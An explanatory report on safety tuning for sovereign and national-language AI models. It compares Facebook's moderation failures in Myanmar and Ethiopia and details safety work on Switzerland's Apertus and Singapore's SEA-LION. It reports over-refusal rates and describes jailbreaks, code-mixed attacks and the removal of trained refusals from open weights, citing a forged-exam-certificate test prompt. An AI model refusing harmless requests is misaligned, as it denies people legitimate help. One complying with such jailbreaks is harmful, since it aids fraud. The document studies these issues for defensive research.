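# Who does the safety tuning for sovereign and national-language AI models

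## What is a sovereign language model, and what is safety tuning?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on enormous amounts of it, which enables it to answer questions, translate and write. American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the leading models, and the American ones learn mostly from English text. Since 2023, many governments have begun to back their own models, known as sovereign models. Safety tuning is the part of a model's training meant to make it refuse harmful requests, or handle them well, without refusing harmless ones. A model can write excellent Thai even if it has had very little safety tuning in Thai.

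### What counts as sovereign

No agreed definition exists. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, went through academic papers, policy reports and industry memos and found that the meaning shifted with the context. They settled on a working definition in three parts:

1. Domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, typically in line with a national AI agenda or with public funding.
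2. The training data comes from local sources, or the developers curate it to reflect the country's languages, culture and values.
3. The developers present the model, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred models.

Others define the term differently. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of sovereign AI projects, and CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts only those with government backing and material public investment. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes adding Welsh to an existing open model, requires only that a model be "developed or adapted under national oversight". The chipmaker Nvidia even applies the label "sovereign-ai" to multilingual models that it fine-tuned itself, as *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional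 Dilemma* (2026) traces the confusion to older, unresolved arguments about sovereignty over the internet and data, and to governments using the word for different goals.

Which models count as sovereign depends on the definition. Chae and colleagues include Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, whereas CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists Qwen as a foreign base model for projects in five other countries. The three-part definition is the most useful for asking who does the safety work, because it starts from who develops the model rather than who owns the data centre.

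A national-language model is, more broadly, any model built to work well in the language of a country or people, whoever pays for it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, mentions a model fluent in Romani that has no government funding and that some Roma fear the police could use for eavesdropping. In Kenya, Jacaranda Health built UlizaLlama to advise expectant and new mothers. Jacaranda's staff check and edit the answers before any mother sees them, according to Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues (2025), in *Sovereign Large Language Models*.

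*Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) found that states most often say they build sovereign models to protect and promote their languages. Chae and colleagues estimate that English made up roughly 92–95% of the training data for GPT-3 and Llama 3. Another motive is control. In 2023, when asked about National Day, a model from Taiwan's national academy gave the date of China's. Chavez thinks training data from China probably contributed. Governments also worry that a foreign provider might raise its prices, change its model or cut their country off. They hope a home-built model will attract engineers and investment and keep skills in the country. Few expect to replace foreign models outright. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) describes sovereign models as typically running beside commercial and open-source ones, for selected public uses.

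Refusing harmful requests is not among these motives. Chae and colleagues suspect that putting cultural fit first leads projects to underrate safety. Bondarenko and colleagues find "ethical and legal compliance" among the priorities of national AI strategies, but by this they mean international principles, data protection and public oversight rather than how a model answers a particular question.

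### How developers make one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages, which are sometimes carried out by different developers. The most expensive stage is pretraining, in which a model processes a vast body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to get better at predicting that text. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller models cost far less, and CNAS finds that about 40% of sovereign model projects train from scratch, though all of the resulting models are far behind the frontier.

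The cheaper route starts from a base model, which somebody else has already trained and released. The national project (the organisation or consortium that builds and maintains the new model) then trains it further on large amounts of local-language text, a step called continued pretraining. Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, from scratch and built the second on Meta's Llama 3. Of the 25 projects in the CNAS index that disclose a base model, 14 use Llama. A project that takes this route may inherit some safety training along with the language skills, although Chae and colleagues found that Thai and Nordic adaptations of Llama 3 were easier to attack than the original.

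After pretraining, a model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training makes it more reliable. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example prompts and the answers they want, and training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. Developers call this instruction tuning when the prompts are instructions, such as "summarise this letter" or "explain this law". A powerful model can write many of the examples instead of people.

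In preference training, an annotator or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses these judgements to train a separate scoring model, then rewards the language model for answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation doesn't use a scoring model. It takes pairs of "chosen" and "rejected" answers and adjusts the language model to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) always use a refusal as the chosen answer to a harmful prompt. They obtained the rejected answers from a version of Llama whose refusal mechanism had been deliberately disabled, and collected over 4,000 pairs in each of 12 European languages.

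Two further safeguards supplement the training. A guard model is a separate classifier that screens prompts, answers, or both. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave so that developers can find and fix its faults.

### One request, followed through

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains harmful test prompts in seven African languages, and one of the milder ones shows how the stages fit together. The user has heard that people can get good grades in Sokoto, in northern Nigeria, without sitting some exams, and asks how to forge results from WAEC, which runs West African school-leaving exams, or JAMB, which runs Nigeria's university entrance test. Suppose someone types this in Yorùbá into a new national model.

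A low-resource language is one with little digital text, few labelled datasets and few trained annotators, however many people speak it. Yorùbá, for example, is low-resource even though it has more than 10 million speakers.

Before pretraining, the developers could filter out texts that explain document fraud, but this offers weak protection. Filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the mix of languages on the web makes it harder. A model could also learn about forgery from English pages and explain it in Yorùbá.

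Supervised fine-tuning offers a better chance. If the examples include requests for forged certificates, each with a polite refusal and perhaps directions for replacing a lost one, the model may treat this request the same way, though it may not if all the examples are in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refuse harmful requests less often in lower-resource languages but still answer harmless ones. The researchers could still identify the harmful requests from the models' internal activity, so the models had represented the harm but complied anyway.

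Preference training can reinforce this with a pair of answers to the same prompt, one that refuses and one that explains which stamps to copy. Someone has to read Yorùbá well enough to tell a refusal from an answer that opens with a warning and then gives the instructions.

A guard model could then stop whatever training missed, if it also reads Yorùbá and was trained on what WAEC is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such filters as very effective, but notes that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. But Chavez found that the makers of sovereign models generally release them openly. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the guard and, with some effort, remove the refusals trained into it.

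Red-teamers would try the request in plain Yorùbá and then in a mix of Yorùbá and English, as bilingual speakers often write. Akinode and colleagues include a mixed version for that reason. Finding a successful attack helps only if the developers turn it into new training examples or a new rule for the guard, so the project must still have people and time for another round. After release, operators can watch for abuse on the services they host, but not on copies that others run.

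### How researchers measure safety

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because they look harmful. A question about how to replace a lost WAEC certificate is a good test of over-refusal.

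Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measured both across 60 languages. They translated 200 harmful English prompts, swapping the harmful details for others of the same kind, and made harmless versions by putting innocent details into the same sentences. They also put localised versions inside a jailbreak, text designed to get past a refusal. The table gives some of their results, including those for two versions of Apertus, the Swiss sovereign model.

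| Model | Attack success, translated | Attack success, with jailbreak | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 0.2% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Apertus 8B (2025) | 10.1% | 31.8% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.9% | 24.6% | 25.1% |

The second version of Apertus was much harder to attack with plain translated prompts than the first, but also much more likely to refuse a harmless one. The jailbreak undid most of the gain in resistance, so an attack success rate means little unless the attack is specified. The trade-off is not inevitable, since Qwen does well in every column, although it refused 17% of the harmless prompts in a second set. The over-refusal figures may also be too high, because safety experts fluent in the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels in samples that Neuwinger and colleagues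 showed them.

In low-resource languages, a model may also give a harmless answer because it did not understand the prompt. Akinode and colleagues label such answers "deflected". From English to African languages, refusals by OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 fell from 56.3% to 17.8% and deflections rose from 3.8% to 44.1%, while harmful answers barely changed, at 39.9% and 38.1%. The model often failed to understand the prompts in African languages, so its refusal rate is a better guide to its safety there than its rate of harmful answers. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports something similar for four small models in Chinese and Hindi. In an audit of 200 non-harmful answers, 40% were classed as genuine refusals and 51.5% as deflections or failures of language. Larger models mostly did refuse. For a national project, better language training could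 turn deflections into competent harmful answers unless refusals improve with it.

Most of these scores also depend on another model as judge. Krasnodębska and colleagues used two guard models and brought in a third model when the two disagreed. Akinode and colleagues checked their judge against three native speakers per language and found that agreement dropped in the lower-resource languages. Human checking corrects for this, but they note that it makes safety testing much more expensive.

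### Why safety and capability draw on the same pool

Capability post-training and safety tuning use the same methods on different examples. Capability post-training teaches a model to do things like draft a letter or solve an equation in good Lithuanian, while safety tuning teaches it how to respond when someone asks for forged exam results. Both need fluent native speakers with good judgement, so the more time annotators spend writing refusals, the less they have for writing maths solutions.

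The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls post-training "highly labour-intensive" and adds that machine-written examples are reducing the work. They help less with safety tuning because, as Neuwinger and colleagues explain, a well-behaved model often refuses to write or even translate harmful prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues got round this by removing the harmful words before translation and filling them in afterwards. They say that recruiting native speakers for such unpleasant material is costly and slow.

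Computing power is also a constraint, though a smaller one. Each extra round of safety training or testing uses chips that could otherwise run a capability experiment, and a guard model needs computing power for every query after release.

Time may be a tighter constraint. Post-training comes after pretraining, so a delay in pretraining leaves less time for every later stage, and red-teamers can't start until they have a working model. The CNAS entry for A.X K1, a South Korean sovereign model, lists about 73 days of pretraining in a project of about four months. If the stages did not overlap, that left about seven weeks for data preparation, post-training and testing combined.

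Careless safety tuning can make a model less useful by leading it to refuse harmless requests. But Krasnodębska and colleagues found that preference training on refusals in several languages could make a model safer without lowering its score on a multilingual test of general knowledge.

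## What happened when social media platforms neglected smaller languages?

Social media companies ran into this problem about a decade before language model makers did. They enforce their rules about what people may post through content moderation, in which software and users flag posts and reviewers decide what to remove. In Myanmar, Facebook ran this system for years with hardly anyone who could read Burmese. The case is unusually well documented because UN investigators, journalists, human rights researchers and a consultancy that Facebook hired all examined it.

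### Burmese, from one reviewer to 99

Myanmar came online very fast. Reuters reported in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) that only 1.1% of the population used the internet in 2012. Then the government let foreign phone companies in, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and operators began offering Facebook without data charges. By 2018 Facebook had 18 million active users in a country of about 50 million, and many of them used no other site.

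Hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar, also spread on Facebook. In August 2017 Rohingya militants attacked police posts, and the army responded with a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove about 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. In 2018 a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there was enough evidence to investigate and prosecute senior officers for genocide. The mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response "slow and ineffective".

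Reuters used staff messages and interviews with former reviewers to work out how many people had been checking Burmese posts. The last row of the table comes from Facebook's own account, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018).

| When | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Users in Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1, a contractor in Dublin | no figure |
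| Early 2015 | 2 | no figure |
| During 2015 | about 4, in Manila and Dublin | 7.3 million |
| 2016–2017 | never disclosed | no figure |
| June 2018 | about 60 contractors in Kuala Lumpur, besides a few staff in Dublin | 18 million |
| November 2018 | 99 | about 20 million |

In 2015, then, there was one reviewer for about 1.8 million users. By the end of 2018 there was one for about 200,000.

Sources disagree on how many Burmese speakers Facebook had in 2018. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) cites a book by the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, who put the number at five in April. That month, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, told the US Senate that the company was hiring dozens more. Frenkel and Kang may have counted only employees, not contractors, since a former employee told Reuters that Facebook had three full-time Burmese speakers in Dublin that April.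 Facebook has never given a number for 2017, the year of the massacres.

Working conditions made the small team even less effective. In Manila, where the consulting firm Accenture first ran the operation for Facebook, English speakers handled posts from Myanmar. One of them recalled telling Facebook "I don't know the language" when a post might be hate speech. Reviewers worked through a queue of posts, most of which users had reported, and did not search for hate speech themselves. Former reviewers said they often had to judge 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each. Facebook replied that it set no quota and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed.

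### A script the software could not read

Software might have made up for the shortage of people, but it did not work well with how Burmese speakers typed. Computers store text as numbers, and the international standard Unicode sets which number stands for which character. Most phones in Myanmar used a different encoding, Zawgyi, which uses the same range of numbers but assigns them differently, so a program cannot always tell which characters the writer meant. Zawgyi also allows a vowel to be stored before or after its consonant, even though the text looks the same on the screen.

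A classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort harmful posts from harmless ones, may process two versions of a slur as unrelated strings, even though a human reader sees them as identical.

*Integrating autoconversion* describes Facebook's remedy. Engineers trained a model on Facebook posts whose encoding they knew, so that it could estimate whether new text was more likely to be Zawgyi or Unicode. They chose Facebook posts because these contain more slang, abbreviations and typing errors than ordinary web pages. They then converted all text to Unicode before passing it to the classifiers. Very short comments remained difficult. The fix was fairly simple, and part of it came from a free library that Google had published, but Facebook put it in place only around 2018.

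Facebook's automatic translation also failed. Reuters found an August 2017 post that told readers to kill every "kalar" (a slur for Muslims) they saw in Myanmar. Facebook translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The company said it used a separate system to detect hate speech.

Facebook's detection system did improve. Of the Myanmar hate speech that Facebook acted on in the last quarter of 2017, it found 13% before any user reported it. By the third quarter of 2018, that share had risen to 63% of about 64,000 items, according to Warofka. But because the percentages cover only posts that Facebook acted on, they leave out posts that both the software and users missed, and reports that reviewers wrongly rejected.

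The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar found a Facebook post that called a human rights defender a traitor for allegedly helping the mission. Commenters had urged people to find him and kill him. The mission reported the post four times with the ordinary reporting tool, and each time Facebook answered that the post did not break its rules. Facebook took it down several weeks later, after the mission went through a contact inside the company. Months after that, the mission found at least 16 copies still circulating. In August 2018, Reuters and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images on Facebook attacking Rohingya or other Muslims, some of them up to six years old.

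Nobody knows how much violence better moderation would have prevented. The army was running its own propaganda operation, and the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) traces the military's role through 43 pages that Facebook removed only in August 2018. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook paid for but BSR had editorial control over, warned against overestimating the company's part, since the state had the first duty to protect people. Amnesty doubts the power of moderation because, it argues, Facebook's ranking algorithms showed inflammatory posts to more people, as such posts kept users on the site, and reviewers would always have been chasing posts that the company was promoting. Myanmar is therefore much better evidence of how a company can leave a language unprotected than of how much harm results.

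### Ethiopia, and where the money went

Facebook already had the experience of Myanmar when a two-year civil war broke out in northern Ethiopia in November 2020. Amnesty International (2023) concluded that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had again contributed to serious human rights abuses, this time against Tigrayans. Addis Standard, reporting on the same investigation, wrote that Ethiopian civil society groups and human rights experts had repeatedly warned the company.

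The killing of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in Bahir Dar, is now the subject of a court case. In October 2021 a Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigrayan side in the war. Users called him a snake, and some urged others to act quickly, complaining that the posts would only warn him. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead, according to Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*.

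His son Abrham Meareg says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and that it did nothing. In 2022 he sued Meta in Kenya with Fisseha Tekle of Amnesty and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. Nearly four years later no court had heard the case, according to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026), and it was due back before the High Court on 12 November 2026. The claim that Facebook's algorithms spread the posts remains an allegation.

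In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave the US Congress a large cache of the company's internal documents. Amnesty read many of them and concluded that Facebook had favoured English-speaking markets, above all the United States, and that its classifiers worked very poorly in other languages. According to one document, which The New York Times reported that October, Facebook assigned 87% of the time budgeted for classifying misinformation to the United States, while North Americans made up about a tenth of daily users. Facebook said the figures were incomplete because they left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries.

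A platform can give a language more attention and still moderate it badly. In 2022 BSR published a second assessment for Meta, on the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. During the fighting, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR found that the company had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and left up more harmful content in Hebrew. Some of the Arabic posts had gone to reviewers who did not know the dialect. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, reported that platforms in North Africa also gave posts in Maghrebi Arabic to moderators from other parts of the Arab world.

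Wrongful removal of content on social media is comparable to over-refusal in AI models. A company can cause it by making heavy use of a poor classifier. Counting the staff or tools assigned to "Arabic" would not have revealed this problem.

### What Facebook changed, and changed back

Mia Garlick, Facebook's policy director for the region, admitted to Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond" to local groups in Myanmar. During 2018 Facebook set up a team for Myanmar that included engineers, policy staff and reviewers. It banned 20 military individuals and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief. It began removing false stories that might lead to imminent violence and limiting the spread of suspect posts while reviewers looked at them. It also published some figures for Myanmar alone, which the UN mission had complained it could not get.

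Facebook invested heavily in Myanmar after 2018, and activists there later told Amnesty that moderation had improved in some respects. But in March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness took eight examples of hate speech from the UN mission's published reports and submitted them to Facebook as advertisements in Burmese. Facebook approved all eight.

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would aim for "more speech and fewer mistakes". Its automated systems would focus on illegal content and the most severe violations, and the company would accept catching fewer of the less severe ones. According to Human Rights Myanmar, Meta's own global figures show that it removed far less content for violence and incitement and for hateful conduct in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2024.

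Between August 2025 and July 2026, the same organisation collected 232 Facebook posts from Myanmar that, in its judgement, international human rights law would allow or require a state to restrict. More than half targeted the Rohingya. The researchers watched each post for a month before reporting any, and 132 disappeared. They then reported the other 100 from ordinary accounts inside Myanmar. Facebook accepted three of the reports, rejected 89 and never decided the remaining eight. Appeals against the rejections succeeded 15% of the time. By the end, more than a third of the 232 posts were still up.

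The disappearance of 132 posts is a better result than any the UN mission saw in 2018, although some users may have deleted their own posts. The sample is also unrepresentative, and it leaves out the most dangerous posts because the researchers reported those immediately. The reporting tool, however, seems about as useless as the UN mission found it. Many rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after a post was reported. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that Facebook may close some reports automatically when a deadline passes, but it could not confirm this or determine whether the January 2025 policy had caused any of these results.

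Explicit calls for violence were very rare in the posts it describes. Most of the posts mocked a group's identity, accused all its members of crimes or spread invented stories about them, and almost two-thirds combined several of these. This matters for language models as well, because a filter for threats would let nearly all of these posts through. Recognising them takes someone who knows what a particular story about Muslims has led to before.

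### Why it happened

Facebook assigned staff to languages according to how much their markets were worth. A former employee told Amnesty that the company was reluctant to hire for every country and so would "only staff 'important' countries". That is one person's account, but the budget in the Haugen documents is consistent with it. Cost cannot have been the obstacle. Reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned about $850 to $1,000 a month, so 100 of them would have earned between $1 million and $1.2 million a year. Even if managers, offices and Accenture's fee had made the total ten times higher, it would have been less than 0.1% of Facebook's 2017 profit of $15.9 billion.

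Finding Burmese speakers was harder than paying them. Accenture moved the operation from Manila to Kuala Lumpur partly because it expected to recruit them more easily there. Facebook defended outsourcing by saying that such firms specialise in building teams quickly. BSR also foresaw that hiring for Myanmar would lead people in other countries to expect the same. It suggested that Facebook base such decisions on the severity of the risk, its market share and its ability to change things, and did not include revenue among the criteria.

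Facebook also launched in Myanmar before it had the means to make the service safe there. People could post in Burmese, but the interface, including the form for reporting a post, was in English, which most of them did not speak. The UN mission later advised platforms to study the likely effect on human rights before entering a new market, particularly one with ethnic or religious tensions. The Verge (2018) compared this advice with Facebook's actions. Facebook launched a version for Myanmar in 2015, added the country to its free internet scheme a year later, and soon had 20 million users there, but the human rights assessment came in 2018. Facebook did not drive all of this growth. The former head of Telenor Myanmar, a phone company, said that offering Facebook without data charges had been entirely Telenor's idea.

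Engineers had also built the tools with English in mind. Zawgyi caused trouble, and people in Myanmar told BSR that there was also too little Burmese text with English translations for machine learning to work well. The classifiers missed so much that Facebook depended on users to report posts. But the English form made reporting harder, and only a handful of people could read the reports that came in.

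Facebook received warnings from Myanmar, but they seldom reached anyone who could act on them. In November 2013 Aela Callan, a documentary filmmaker, met the company's head of communications and public policy to describe the hate speech she had found. He put her in touch with Facebook's project for expanding internet access and with two officials, one of whom worked with civil society groups. She said none of them could deal with the actual problem. Matt Schissler, a researcher, sent the company examples through much of 2014 and gave a talk at its headquarters in March 2015. Two months later David Madden, who had founded a technology hub in Yangon, gave a talk there to about a dozen staff in the room and more by video.

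Even the government had trouble reaching the company. During riots in Mandalay in July 2014, officials asked a consultant, Chris Tun, to contact it. He failed at first, and the government briefly blocked the site. Officials later began to report posts, but Tun said, "We had to translate it into English for them."

Facebook came to rely on local groups in Myanmar as unpaid moderators. In April 2018 Zuckerberg credited the company's systems with catching inflammatory messages the previous September. Six Myanmar organisations replied, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and he apologised. One person told BSR that Facebook seemed to have outsourced the job to groups that lacked the resources to do it.

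Finally, outsiders could not see the moderation figures. A Facebook official told Reuters that it was "impossible to know" how many Burmese speakers worked on moderation worldwide, and the early headcounts came out only because employees had mentioned them in a private Facebook group with activists. In 2026 Meta again publishes its enforcement figures worldwide rather than by country, and it has gone from quarterly to half-yearly reports.

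The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires very large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each of the EU's official languages. In its first report, in late 2023, X listed 2,294 for English, 81 for German and one for Polish, a language with about 40 million speakers. The English figure overstates coverage of European posts, since English-speaking moderators also deal with posts from outside Europe. But X still had only one moderator for Polish, and without the law nobody outside the company would have known. Platforms had no such reporting duty for Burmese or Amharic.

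### Does the comparison with language models hold?

Burmese was a small part of Facebook's business, but a national AI project in Thailand exists because of the Thai language. Its staff speak Thai, know how people actually type it, and live among the people who will complain if the model behaves badly. Thai activists should therefore be able to warn the developers without travelling to California.

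Safety is also a different task for a model than for a platform. Facebook had to judge new posts by other people constantly, whereas what a model learns in safety tuning applies in every conversation. A chatbot has no news feed to spread one person's hateful post to a million others, and if Amnesty is right about ranking algorithms, Facebook's feed did more damage than its lack of reviewers. A national model with a few thousand users can't do the harm that a network with 18 million did, although its users can still post what it writes on Facebook.

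However, a developer bears more responsibility when its model produces the text. Under the UN's principles on business and human rights, a company may cause a harm, contribute to it, or merely be linked to it through its products. BSR put Facebook in the last category for hate speech because users had written the posts. Amnesty disagrees and says that Meta contributed. A developer whose model writes a leaflet against a minority on request could hardly claim to be merely linked to the harm.

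Putting the national language first also helps less than it seems to. Almost all the posts that Reuters collected were in Burmese, the majority's language, and they targeted people whom the state refused even to call Rohingya. A Burmese-speaking annotator who shared the state's view might see nothing wrong with them. For this reason, people BSR interviewed wanted Facebook to hire staff from diverse backgrounds.

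Speakers of Myanmar's other languages could be left out altogether. Zawgyi could encode only Burmese, not Shan or Mon, so even the way people typed kept some languages off the platform. A national project can repeat this by assuming that everyone in the country speaks one official language. Speakers of the other languages would then be in roughly the position Burmese speakers were in with Facebook, as a small group whose needs cost extra to meet.

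Having local staff can also expose a company to government pressure. Most of the people BSR spoke to wanted Facebook to put staff in Myanmar, but some feared that the government would threaten those employees or seize equipment to get its way. BSR was not sure that Facebook could have banned the generals if it had had employees in the country. A national AI project may be even more exposed, because all its employees are in the country and the government often funds it.

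When Facebook banned Myanmar's generals, a year after the army's campaign began, their pages came down everywhere at once. A model developer who acts that late cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

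## Who does the safety tuning in national projects?

A project that releases its weights openly has to do most of its safety work before release. Somebody must find or write harmful prompts and suitable answers to them, judge the model's own answers, test the finished model and decide whether it is good enough to publish. Two national projects, Switzerland's Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION, have described their training in enough detail to show who did much of this. Both teams relied heavily on other people's data and other companies' models, then tested the results themselves.

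### Apertus: Swiss principles, borrowed examples

Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released the first version in September 2025 and had trained it from scratch, so it could not inherit refusals from a base model. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) lists contributors under pretraining, pretraining data, post-training, evaluation and infrastructure, with no separate heading for safety. Thirty-five people worked on post-training and 19 on evaluation, including six who did both.

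Supervised fine-tuning used about 4.2 million examples. Only 226 of them taught the model the Swiss AI Charter, the project's own principles for how it should behave. The other examples most clearly about safety came from American organisations. Of these, 46,808 came from Nvidia's collection for chat and safety, and 10,793 came from CoCoNot, an Allen Institute for AI dataset for teaching models when to decline a request. The team did far more of its own work on language. It assembled about 46,000 examples in Romansh, a national language with roughly 60,000 speakers. These examples cover dictionary entries, translation and the differences between the language's written varieties.

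For preference training, the team took most of its prompts from another Allen Institute collection. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B sorted them into ordinary prompts and controversial ones, where a good answer depends on a person's values. To check the sorting, volunteers at the two universities labelled 800 prompts. Qwen matched their labels 73% of the time, which is reasonable for such a vague task, since two volunteers agreed with each other only 66% of the time. The team then added controversial prompts from two other collections, for a total of about 381,000 ordinary prompts and 73,000 controversial ones. Five Llama and Qwen models answered the prompts, and Apertus added ten answers of its own to each.

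A ready-made scoring model from Skywork, a Chinese developer, rated the answers to ordinary prompts, and Qwen rated the answers to controversial ones. Qwen received the full Charter, a question and an answer, and had to reply with only a score from 1 to 9. Training then made high-scoring answers more likely.

Apertus was therefore trained on a Chinese model's interpretation of Swiss principles. If Qwen misjudges a sensitive subject, Apertus may learn the same mistake. To check Qwen's judging, the team used Qwen to make a good answer worse step by step, then tested whether its scores fell accordingly. This test shows that Qwen can generally distinguish good answers from bad ones, but it can't reveal a blind spot, because Qwen both wrote and graded the bad answers.

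The team ran five safety benchmarks, four of them in English. The fifth, LinguaSafe, covers 12 languages but none of Switzerland's four national languages (German, French, Italian and Romansh), although post-training covered 149 languages. Its results were fairly even across the languages it tested. On crime, the larger model's severity-weighted scores, where lower is better, ranged from about 38 in Vietnamese to 44 in Korean, with English at 39. Hernández-Cano and colleagues concede that their testing did not cover all the languages in the training data.

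The developers also tested the released models by hand for help with weapons, medical disinformation, false claims about private individuals, and propaganda in low-resource languages. By their own assessment, the models had room for improvement but no problems that would have justified a delay. They set up a public page where users could report bad answers.

The team decided not to train the model to resist jailbreaks. It argued that anyone with the weights can remove such training, so this protection "must be delegated to guardrails in production", meaning filters that the model's operator adds around it. The team is right that people with the weights can remove the training, but users of an ordinary chatbot can't, so resistance inside the model still helps in their case. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, a jailbreak roughly tripled the 8B version's attack success rate, which is consistent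 with the team's decision.

Those tests were not independent either. Max Neuwinger, Hanna Yukhymenko and Imanol Schlag, who ran them, all worked on Apertus 1.5, and Schlag is one of the project's three leaders. But the results they published make their own model look bad, which is a good reason to believe them.

Because users can undo post-training, the team also filtered the pretraining data to remove personal information, toxic text and websites whose owners had opted out. But toxicity filters detect abusive language, so they can miss harmful instructions that contain none, such as how to forge an exam certificate.

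### Apertus 1.5, and a safety stage that one model skipped

The second version followed in July 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a larger post-training effort in *Apertus 1.5*. About 16,000 of the 3.7 million text examples for supervised fine-tuning concerned safety. They also added a short final stage to bring the model closer to the Charter.

In this stage, the model answers a prompt, and a newer Qwen model reads the answer alongside the Charter and writes feedback on how to improve it. The team adds that feedback to the prompt and recalculates the model's probability for each word of its original answer. Words that conflict with the feedback generally become less likely. The team then trains the model towards these new probabilities with the feedback removed from the prompt.

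All 8,354 prompts came from an English-language safety dataset by Gretel, an American data company. The team used only the dataset's questions, not its answers. The team also tried three other prompt collections, which worked less well, and found no measurable benefit from using more prompts.

The team also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers instead of using Qwen. Self-criticism aligned the model better with the Charter, winning 73.2% of comparisons against 67.4% when Qwen was the critic, but lowered its maths score by about 3%. The team chose Qwen to protect the maths score, giving up some alignment and some independence from a foreign model.

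The team released the 70B model without this stage because it had lowered the model's capabilities in early experiments, most visibly in maths. After the release, the team traced the problem to inconsistent tokenizer settings between two training runs (a tokenizer splits text into the pieces a model reads). Training was stable with the corrected settings.

Omitting the final stage probably did little harm. Ordinary preference training had already raised the 70B model's safety score by 5.4 points and its Charter score by 21.3, and the corrected final stage would have improved Charter alignment by only another 2.4%. The stage took only two hours to run on 128 chips for the smaller model, but finding the fault might have taken longer, and the team chose to release the model without the stage rather than wait.

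The 70B version is also the one the public is most likely to use. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announces a standalone chat service and says it runs the 70B reasoning model.

A final stage of only safety prompts might explain part of the rise in over-refusal that Neuwinger and colleagues measured between the two 8B versions, but preference training or the new fine-tuning data could equally have caused it.

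Manual tests before release covered nine areas this time, including offensive cybersecurity, sexual abuse, and images or audio with hidden instructions. The team also now requires people to accept an acceptable use policy before downloading the model. The project can send these users updates, so if the team finds a fault, it can at least tell those running an old copy.

### SEA-LION: safety by way of Nvidia

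AI Singapore, a national research programme based at the National University of Singapore, builds SEA-LION. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists 31 authors from AI Singapore and Nanyang Technological University. One of them, Yosephine Susanto, is also lead author of the paper on SEA-HELM, the benchmark that AI Singapore uses to test its models. The project had to create its own tests because, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, which members of the SEA-LION and Apertus teams helped to write, no good ones existed for Lao or Khmer, or for longer conversations in Malay and Tagalog.

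Since first moving to Meta's Llama, the SEA-LION team has also built on models from Google and Alibaba, and version 4.8 uses Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Each change of base model gives SEA-LION a different starting point on safety, so a test of one version reveals little about the next. Documentation has sometimes come late. In February 2026, *OpenSeal* (2026), which describes another Southeast Asian model, noted that SEA-LION v4 was already in use without a technical report or academic paper.

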